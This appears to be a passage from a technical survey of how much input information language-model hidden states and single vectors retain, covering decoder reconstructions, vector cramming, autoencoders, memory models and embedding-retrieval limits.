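*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) defines gist as an input's overall meaning, as opposed to its specific facts. High topic scores may not show that a state keeps the gist, because a decoder might get them by writing typical text. Many Wikipedia passages, for example, are the opening of someone's biography.

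Producing typical text can't earn a high score without information from the hidden state. Given no text, the answering model identified the intent of only 7% of the harmful requests. Rep2Text's topic score has no such baseline, because Zhao and colleagues report only word overlap, BERTScore and training loss for their control with unrelated passages. The adapted Vec2Text provides a rough substitute. On the patient summaries, it produced unrelated or repetitive text, such as a sentence about a man who was born and died in New York City. Its topic score was 0.21, well below Rep2Text's 0.64.

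Once a decoder has identified the kind of text, however, a typical example of that kind scores very well for topic. The reconstruction about Metro Boomin got full marks for topic too. In another example, the original described a chip for receiving digital television, and the decoder produced specifications for a wireless device. The judge gave this reconstruction 0 for structure, 0 for entities and 0.8 for topic. A high topic score is therefore good evidence that the state reveals a text's category, but weak evidence that it reveals anything narrower.

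Li and colleagues found the same difference between coarse and specific facts without using a topic rating. They had Llama 3 answer questions about athletes from texts that another model had reconstructed from single hidden states. Llama 3 named the right sport 49% of the time and the right playing position 21% of the time, compared with 76% and 59% when it was given the original texts. Sports are easier to guess than positions, which may account for part of the difference.

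How much gist a decoder recovers also depends on what its training rewarded. To train AVPO, Zhao and colleagues sampled eight reconstructions of each text and taught the decoder to prefer those that best supported answers to questions about it. They tested it on texts of at most 64 tokens, with one gist question and one detail question per text. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four rounds of this training raised the gist score from 0.42 to 0.59 and the detail score from 0.50 to 0.62. The hidden states did not change, so before this training the decoder had missed much of the information in them. Some of the gain may not reflect better recovery, because the reconstructions grew from 27 to 49 words on average, which gave them more chances to include the right answer, and because the same model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores.

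In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B, rewarding the decoder for gist alone raised the gist score from 0.25 to 0.36 but reduced the overlap in names and numbers from 0.23 to 0.20.

Dingeto proposes checking individual claims instead of whole descriptions. The test changes one claim in a description written by one network and measures how much worse a second network reconstructs the hidden state from the changed description. The test can still mislead, because two networks trained together can develop a private code in which a false claim helps the second network reconstruct the state.

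### The most readable layer

In Llama-3.1-8B, Rep2Text recovers the most from hidden states in layers 10 to 15 of 32. In later layers, recovery of wording and structure drops much faster than recovery of topic. Between layers 10 and 30, the structure score falls from 0.66 to 0.53, the entity score from 0.74 to 0.69, and the topic score from 0.91 to 0.88. The pattern is similar in Mistral 7B, but in Gemma-7B all of these scores are highest at layer 26 of 28.

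The final layer need not be the most readable, because its output goes only to the unembedding matrix to predict the next token. States in lower layers also supply keys and values to later positions. Training therefore doesn't reward keeping a name or a date in the final layer unless it affects the next token, though it doesn't necessarily penalize keeping it either. Each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, so old details can survive, and attention can still bring in new ones. The balance between these effects may differ between models, which would allow for a case like Gemma.

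The AVPO study found a different pattern for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Of the six layers tested, layer 27 or 31 gave the best results for every trained method. AVPO did best at layer 31 even before its preference training, so that training can't be the reason. Unlike Rep2Text, the study used the chat version of the model, more varied texts, and questions instead of word overlap to measure recovery. Questions about gist might favour late layers, where Rep2Text's topic score stays high, but recovery of details in the AVPO study also generally improved with depth. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

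### How the training task changes what a layer keeps

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained six-layer transformers with the same architecture and data to predict the next word, fill in masked words, or translate. For the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they sorted the states in each layer into 10,000 clusters and calculated how much a state's cluster reveals about the token at that position.

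In the next-word model, this information declined from layer to layer, while information about the next token increased. It declined less in the translation model, whose decoder still needs this information to translate the words. In the masked-word model, it declined at first and then recovered in the top two layers, because that model has to output the token at the same position. A single state can regain information from other positions through attention.

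The decline is in the information that survives clustering, while the exact mutual information stays constant in an injective model. The measurements also provide little information about the rest of the input. In a separate test, though, Voita and colleagues found that the next-word model's states became less closely related to the preceding token in higher layers.

### Which inputs give nearly the same state

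When a decoder writes "John Duncan" instead of "William Robertson Nicoll", the name may hardly affect the state, or the decoder may have missed its effect. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, developed a method that can tell these apart:

1. A trained decoder generates many different inputs that might have produced a given state.
2. The original model processes each of them.
3. The method keeps the inputs whose states lie within a chosen distance of the given one, for example a tenth of that state's length.

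At that level of precision, the state encodes whatever the remaining inputs have in common. If they included passages about ministers with different names, the name would have little effect on the state.

One experiment used a small transformer that counts letters. For an input such as "ggcgm|g:", it has to output 3, the number of times "g" occurs before the bar. After the first attention step, the state at the "g" after the bar identified the letter but not the exact count, since inputs with three or four g's gave similar states. The feedforward block then moved the states for different counts further apart. In the second layer, the state at the colon retained the count but not which letter had been counted, which the model doesn't need to predict the next token.

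The method can also explain mistakes. A model that added three-digit numbers was right 98% of the time. Just before the first digit of the answer, its state held the two hundreds digits and whether the tens digits carry, but not reliably whether the ones digits do. Huang and colleagues traced all the model's errors to this gap. In 256 + 347, for example, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry from 6 + 7 changes the first digit of the answer from 5 to 6.

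"Forgotten" here means that a change moves the state by less than a threshold, which Huang and colleagues adjusted until they could recognise a clear pattern, so the states for "g" and "c" can still differ slightly. The decoder might also miss some inputs that belong in the set, which would make the state seem more specific than it is. They checked for this in one task by listing the possible inputs. The largest model they studied had 1.5 billion parameters.

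### How varied the states are

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, estimated the entropy, or total variety, of the states without reconstructing any text. They ran 262,144 texts through Llama 3.2 1B and collected the states at the 1st, 2nd, 4th and so on up to the 1,024th token. For each layer and position, they trained an autoencoder to convert a state's 2,048 numbers into 8,192 zeros and ones, then reconstruct the state from them. They estimated the entropy from how often each digit is one.

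The estimates rise with the length of the text and then level off. In deeper layers they reach higher values and level off at longer lengths, but they stay below 700. Cho and colleagues conclude that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. If the unit is bits, 700 is enough to specify about 41 arbitrary Llama tokens.

The states could hold more or less than that figure. Adding up the entropies of separate digits overstates the total if the digits are related, and the training discourages only relationships between pairs. Converting the states to zeros and ones loses detail, which lowers the estimate. The printed formula omits the term for a digit being zero, so it would give a fair coin half a bit instead of one. The estimates were accurate for artificial data of known entropy, but the true value for real hidden states is unknown. The levelling off is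 more informative than the number, and it fits Badger's finding that a decoder recovers only a handful of tokens at any length.

Longer prompts can make the states less varied. Cho and colleagues gave the model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, preceded by up to eight solved examples. Adding examples lowered the estimated entropy of the last-token state. They suggest that the examples lead the model to remove information that the task doesn't need. The next token only has to be "positive" or "negative", so most differences between reviews are irrelevant to predicting it.

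## How much one vector can hold, and what different training objectives store

A decoder recovers only a handful of tokens from the last-token state of a long text, although the state has enough bits to store hundreds or thousands. Either a vector can't hold much more in practice, or next-token training doesn't put more into it. To find out which, researchers measure capacity, which is how much input a vector can hold when it is trained or optimised for that purpose. Capacity is different from retention, which is how much input a model keeps when it is trained for some other task.

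### Searching for a vector that produces a text

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, looked for single vectors that make a frozen language model reproduce a given text. Their method, called cramming, works like this:

1. Put a vector of random numbers in front of the text, where the model expects a token embedding.
2. Run the model and compute its loss at predicting each token from the vector and the correct earlier tokens.
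3. Adjust the vector by gradient descent to reduce the loss, leaving the model unchanged, and repeat for up to 5,000 steps.

With one such vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced book excerpts of 1,568 tokens with more than 99% accuracy. Each text needs its own search, which takes up to 20 minutes on an A100 chip. The model never computes this vector by reading the text, so the result shows that a suitable vector exists, but not whether the model's own hidden states resemble it.

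Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits the vector saves, by taking the model's total loss over the text without the vector and subtracting its total loss with the vector.

| Model | Longest book excerpt (tokens) | Longest list of random words (tokens) | Bits saved, books | Bits saved, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
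| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

For the Llama models, one vector holds nearly the same number of bits for books as for random words, although the number of tokens differs by up to a factor of two. Each model seems to have a limit on the number of bits per vector. If encoding a text using the model's predictions alone would take fewer bits than this limit, the model can reproduce the text from the vector. If it would take more, the vector reduces the number of bits needed by about the limit, and errors remain. Random words reach the limit in fewer tokens because the model can't predict any of them. Fan fiction published after the models' release gave the same results as old books, so the models weren't simply reproducing texts from their training data.

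The budget of about 2,100 bits for Llama-3.2-1B is roughly thirty times the 65 to 77 bits estimated from Badger's losses for the last-token state of a Llama model of the same size. The comparison is loose, because a crammed vector is an input that passes through every layer, while the last-token state is an output of the final layer. Still, with a gap this large, limited capacity is unlikely to explain the low retention.

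Even crammed vectors use little of their capacity. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, and cramming uses about 7% of them (4,866 bits). Kuratov and colleagues measure the share in tokens, which gives about 28% for book excerpts, but this counts every token of ordinary prose as 17 bits, as if it were picked at random from the vocabulary. Cramming reduces the number of vectors the model has to process from 1,568 to one, but it doesn't save storage, because the vector takes up slightly more bytes than the text file.

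Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. Cramming also works for models without attention, such as Mamba-1.4B, which reproduced 512 tokens from one vector, as many as the Llama model of similar size.

### The last one percent

The model reached 99% accuracy when it received the correct earlier tokens at every step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) instead made the model continue from its own output. In two sets of runs with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,568 tokens, accuracy fell from above 99.7% to averages of 40% and 1%. The few errors the model made with correct earlier tokens were mostly in the first two tokens, where it has little or no earlier text to go on. When the model continues from its own output, an error in either of those tokens makes it continue a different text.

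Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthen the text gradually. They find a vector that reproduces the first token, use it as the starting point in the search for a vector that reproduces the first two, and continue until the search fails. From the resulting vectors, Llama-3.1-8B generated an average of 1,438 tokens without a mistake. So the original figure of 1,568 was only slightly too high, although many of the original vectors didn't work in practice.

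### What limits a crammed vector

Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the Llama vector saves more than twice as many bits, so the width of the vector isn't the main limit. Tarasov and colleagues tested whether the limit comes from the model that turns the vector back into text. They cut models down to their first few layers, repaired each one with brief training, and counted how many tokens could be crammed into one vector.

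| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | not tested | 1,438 |

They conclude that capacity rises steadily with depth and model size. Depth clearly helps in the Qwen and Llama models, but SmolLM2 doesn't fit the conclusion. It held fewer tokens with all 24 layers than with eight, and with two or four layers it held more than the much larger Qwen3-8B.

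The search itself probably explains part of this. In another experiment, Tarasov and colleagues wrote the vector as Wz + b and adjusted W, z and b together. Because b can be anything, this form can still produce any vector, so it can only change how easily the search finds a good one. With it, the full SmolLM2 went from 335 tokens to 957. The counts in the table are therefore lower bounds on capacity, and some of the differences between models may arise because the search is easier for some than for others.

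### Why crammed vectors are poor substitutes for text

A vector that reproduces a text exactly may not work as a short replacement for it. Tarasov and colleagues put crammed vectors in front of multiple-choice questions, leaving the original text in place. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation, fell from 62% to about 41%, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, an exam on which the model had to write out its answer, it produced no valid answers. A random vector in the same place did almost no harm.

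They traced the damage by blocking attention to the vector in selected layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy but destroyed the reconstruction, while blocking it in the late layers, which attend to the vector most, changed little. So the early processing that lets the model recite the text also disrupts its other abilities.

Tarasov and colleagues describe this as brittle steering rather than an encoding of meaning. The search rewards only recitation, so the vector it finds need not be useful for anything else. Kuratov and colleagues found that searches for the same text from different starting points end at very different vectors, often no more alike than vectors for different texts. However, the original text was still available in the multiple-choice tests, so they measure how much the vector interferes, not how well a model could learn to answer questions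 from the vector alone.

### An estimate of 15,155 tokens

In the paper on structured recurrent mixers, Badger estimates that a vector of 1,024 numbers could hold up to 15,155 tokens of text without loss. At two bytes per number, the vector has 2,048 bytes. The best language models can compress text by a factor of 14.8, so 2,048 bytes could encode about 30,300 bytes of text. Badger converts this to tokens at 0.5 tokens per byte.

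That last factor assumes two bytes per token, which is too few. *Language Mixers IV* reports that Badger's 8,000-token vocabulary averages 3.92 characters per token on web text, and almost every character in English takes one byte. At that length, the estimate drops to about 7,700 tokens. Larger vocabularies have longer tokens and would reduce it further.

The compression factor is also optimistic for Badger's small causal models. It comes from DeepSeek-V3, a very large model that compresses text to 0.54 bits per byte. Badger's models compress it to only about 0.96, which lowers the estimate to around 4,400 tokens. These figures also assume that every bit of the vector is usable. If only the 7% that cramming achieved were usable, about 300 tokens would fit. Badger does call the original number a likely overestimate, but for the different reason that it assumes the decoder adds no compression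 of its own.

### Autoencoders: vectors computed by reading

Cramming does not show whether a network can compute a high-capacity vector in one pass through a text. Badger's autoencoders, also used to check the decoder test, compute such vectors in one pass.

| Autoencoder | Numbers in the vector | Token accuracy, 256 tokens | Token accuracy, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked mixer | 1,024 | 99.6% | 91.8% |
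| Transformer | 512 | 95.4% | 43.3% |

At 512 tokens, the mixer's vector holds roughly 1,700 bits, if we measure the text's information content by the number of bits a small causal model needs to predict it. This is about a tenth of the vector's 16,384 bits and somewhat better than cramming achieves.

Decoders recovered only about 5% of tokens in the correct position from the last-token states of causal models with the same two designs and sizes as the autoencoders' encoders. The encoders had no more capacity than the causal models, so the difference must come from the training objective. This is the best evidence that decoders recover so little from causal models because of next-token training, not the size of the vector.

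The difference between the architectures is less certain, partly because the mixer's vector is twice as wide. Badger reports that transformers also did worse at equal width on simple children's stories, and that widening them brought diminishing returns. But *Language Mixers IV* mentions a transformer encoder that reached an autoencoding loss of 0.289 on 512-token texts, compared with 0.292 for a mixer, so the 43.3% is not a limit on what a transformer can encode.

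The autoencoders failed completely on random tokens, although the mixer's vector could hold them. With a vocabulary of 8,000, each random token takes about 13 bits, so 512 take about 6,600 bits. A simple code could even store each token in its own element of the vector. Autoencoders trained on web text hadn't learned such a code, and their loss on random tokens was higher than an untrained model's. When Badger trained an autoencoder on random tokens from the start, the loss hardly changed.

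The autoencoders' capacity therefore depends on regularities in ordinary text. These regularities need not be specific to one kind of text, since autoencoders trained on general web pages also did well on mathematical pages. Cramming stored nearly 800 tokens of random words because it searches for each text's vector separately, so it doesn't need a general rule for turning texts into vectors.

### A vector that the decoder test underrated

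*Language Mixers IV* describes another kind of vector, an "oracle" memory, which casts doubt on how much the decoder test can detect. An encoder reads the whole text, including tokens the decoder has yet to predict, and passes one vector to a causal decoder. The decoder predicts each token from this vector and the correct earlier tokens. Its loss was about 0.1 nats per token with the vector and about 2.6 without it.

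The losses at all positions add up to an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty about the whole text. Over 512 tokens, a loss of 0.1 nats per token adds up to about 51 nats, or 74 bits. Someone who has the vector and this decoder is missing, on average, at most 74 bits of a text that would otherwise take about 1,900 bits to encode.

*Language Mixers IV* concludes the opposite, that the vector contains only a fraction of the input. When Badger froze the encoder and trained a new decoder to predict all positions at once, the loss was 4.93 nats per token, an entropy ratio of 0.45. But the causal decoder's results had already shown that the information was there. The new decoder couldn't extract it, probably because the vector stored what was needed to correct word-by-word predictions, which was of little use to a decoder without the earlier words.

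Causal models' states scored even lower, about 0.31 to 0.36 for the small models, and there is no evidence that they hold as much information as the oracle vectors. But the same test could miss much of what they hold, so the gap between 5% and 92% probably overstates the difference in information.

### Capacity of recurrent models

Badger also trained several recurrent models as autoencoders on 512-token texts, with vectors of 512 numbers. The entropy ratio was 0.86 for the best structured recurrent mixer, 0.63 for Mamba, and 0.95 for an ordinary masked mixer. After next-token training, the ratios were 0.32 for the structured recurrent mixer and 0.22 for Mamba.

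Design details mattered as much as the type of model. Five versions of the structured recurrent mixer ranged from 0.55 to 0.86. Of two otherwise identical versions, the one whose weights could decline with distance reached 0.78, and the other reached 0.55.

The ranking reversed when Badger tested the models on copying 512 tokens after only 10,000 training steps. At a width of 512, Mamba copied 97% of the tokens correctly, and the structured recurrent mixers copied between 69% and 84%. Badger points out that Mamba needs more computation at the same width. Another reason may be that a model that copies can use its whole running memory, which is much larger in Mamba, while the autoencoder test passes on only one output vector.

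Copying also became less accurate as the number of tokens to copy increased. For one structured recurrent mixer, accuracy fell from over 90% to under 30%. Badger concludes that recurrent models are better suited to processing many short texts at once than a few very long ones.

### The argument that prediction gives no reason to store

Badger offers a general explanation for the low retention of causal models:

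1. A next-token predictor takes a long sequence and outputs one token, so many inputs lead to the same output.
2. A many-to-one function generally has no inverse, so nothing guarantees that the states along the way preserve the input.
3. Predicting one token usually takes only a handful of earlier tokens, and the model can look at all of them again at the next step.
4. A model can therefore reach a low loss without storing the whole input in one state, and training gives it no reason to do so.

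The injectivity theorem is an obvious objection to the second step. Badger again replies that a memory is useful only if someone can feasibly recover the input from it.

That reply is fair, but it means the first two steps add nothing to the argument. Badger also states them in terms of vectors, saying that the model turns a sequence of vectors into a single one. An autoencoder's encoder does the same and retains almost everything, so the many-to-one mapping can't explain a difference in retention between the two networks. The argument therefore depends on steps three and four, which are about what training rewards.

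These steps are also open to the objection that prediction uses context, sometimes from far back in the text, and there is no way to tell in advance which details will be needed. A name on the first page may determine a word on the tenth. Over a whole text, next-token training therefore rewards access to many details.

A transformer can access the name through attention without storing it in its last state. A model without access to earlier positions doesn't have this option, so next-token training should push it to store more. Badger built models that make it possible to test this.

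### Memory models

A memory model cuts a long text into chunks. An encoder turns each chunk into one vector, and a decoder reads the vectors of the earlier chunks followed by the tokens of the current chunk. In most of Badger's experiments, a 1,024-token text has four chunks of 256 tokens, so at the last chunk the decoder receives the first 768 tokens only as three vectors.

Splitting the text into chunks reduces the computation needed. Ordinary attention over n tokens takes on the order of n² steps. With s chunks, the encoder takes about n²/s steps and the decoder about s², and the two are equal when s is n^(2/3). For 1,000 tokens, this gives 100 chunks and about 10,000 steps each for the encoder and decoder, compared with a million for ordinary attention.

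Badger first trained memory models on next-token prediction alone. The vectors improved prediction, and masked mixers with memory learned almost as efficiently as mixers that could see the full text. But decoding the vectors recovered little more of the input than decoding ordinary causal models did. So next-token training stored mainly what helps with typical predictions and left out most of the wording, even when the decoder had no other access to earlier text. This supports step three of the argument more directly than the transformer results do, but it relies on the same kind of decoder that recovered less from the oracle vectors than they held.

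Another test of memory, the copy task, has the model read 512 tokens and then predict them again. The model has the first copy only as vectors, but it sees the correct earlier tokens of the second copy as it predicts each new one. It would therefore get about 42% right by ordinary next-token prediction, even without using the vectors. The blank copy task hides those earlier tokens too, so the model has to reproduce the text from the vectors alone.

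To fix this, Badger trains on the sum of the copying loss and the next-token loss. The table compares models whose encoder and decoder were trained together against models that used a frozen encoder from an autoencoder. The copy columns in the last row show results for blank copying.

| Training | Next token, trained encoder | Copy, trained encoder | Next token, frozen encoder | Copy, frozen encoder |
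|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 43.2% | 43.7% | 42.3% | 42.6% |
| Next token and copy | 42.1% | 86.1% | 40.8% | 82.7% |
| Next token and blank copy | 41.5% | 50.6% | 40.4% | 52.6% |

Models trained only on next-token prediction copied no better than a model without memory. Combined training doubled copy accuracy and lowered next-token accuracy by about one percentage point, or by up to two with blank copying. Blank copying remained much harder, and the models got only half the tokens right, although each vector had to cover just 256 tokens, a length that Badger's autoencoders reconstruct almost perfectly.

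The experiments with frozen encoders also show that decoders don't automatically learn to use the information stored in a vector. At first, decoders that received an autoencoder's vectors copied no better than decoders without any memory. Badger suspects that predicting from the visible tokens was easier to learn, so the decoders learned to ignore the vectors. Decoders that first practised copying with the tokens blanked out, and so had to use the vectors, copied well once the tokens were restored.

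It is less clear whether combined training helps with tasks other than copying. With a frozen encoder, it raised the score for completing computer code from 13.2 to 16.5 and for summaries from 2.9 to 3.4. Scores for answering questions about several documents and for finding a passage in a long text didn't change by more than the margin of error. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, accuracy fell from 18.7% to 17.2%. On SWDE, the score rose from 0 to 0.8, still far below the 21.1 that Badger reports for a transformer with access to the full text.

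One reason may be that a special marker signals when to copy, so training rewards the model for reading out its memory after the marker but not for using the same details during ordinary prediction. Badger suggests mixing in natural texts that require looking something up.

Adapting an existing model hurt performance more. Badger used Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters as the decoder and trained it to copy from memory vectors. The model got better at copying, and its scores on most tests fell only slightly, but its MMLU score dropped from 37.8% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

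### What search models store

Search systems use one vector to stand for a whole text. They turn every document and query into a vector and return the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's. Training pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart.

Training for search adds little recoverable input. When Badger trained causal models further for search, the entropy ratio rose from 0.356 to 0.381 for the masked mixer and fell from 0.31 to 0.29 for the transformer, while token accuracy stayed at around 5%. For a mixer that had started as an autoencoder, a new decoder could recover 77% of the tokens from its vectors before search training but only 5.5% afterwards. Search training had either removed the details or changed their form so much that the decoder could no longer recover them.

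That matters if users can ask about any detail of a document. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit on such systems that holds however their vectors are produced. Suppose there are n documents, and for every possible set of k documents some query should rank exactly those k at the top, with a gap of at least 2γ between their scores and all others. If all vectors have length one and d numbers, then

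C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. The proof compares the queries for two different sets. Each set contains a document that the other lacks, and the two queries must rank these two documents in opposite orders. This is possible only if the queries lie at least 2γ apart, and the packing argument that limits separation margins then limits the number of queries too.

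For γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the formula gives a minimum of 12 numbers per vector for all pairs, 425 for all sets of 100, and 3,296 for all sets of 1,000. Real requirements are higher. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without any text or model, they needed more than 18 numbers per vector to get the right answers for every pair among 100 documents, where the formula gives a minimum of 4.

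They then tested real search models on a deliberately simple task called LIMIT. Each document lists fewer than 50 things that one person likes, and each query asks who likes a particular thing. Every query has two correct answers. With 50,000 documents, the best models' top 100 results included at most about 20% of the correct people. Training one model on similar examples hardly helped.

The theorem can't explain this failure on its own. In a small version with only the 46 documents that are ever correct, vectors of 12 numbers were enough for the task when adjusted directly. Real models, whose vectors have up to 4,096 numbers, placed fewer than 60% of the correct people in their top two results. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this points to other weaknesses.

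Badger proposes low retention as the missing explanation. To answer any possible question about a list, a vector has to store practically the whole list, and a random list is hard to compress. Specifying which 49 of the dataset's 1,850 likes are on a list takes about 320 bits. A crammed vector can hold several times that, but decoders seem to get well under 100 bits from the last-token state of a small Llama model, which makes the explanation plausible. No one has measured how many bits the search models' own vectors hold, so the explanation is untested.

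Search also requires more of a vector than reconstruction does. A trained decoder can use many layers to extract a detail, whereas a search system compares two vectors with a single dot product, so a detail can be present in the vector without affecting the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the 46 documents as text instead of comparing vectors, answered all 1,000 queries correctly.
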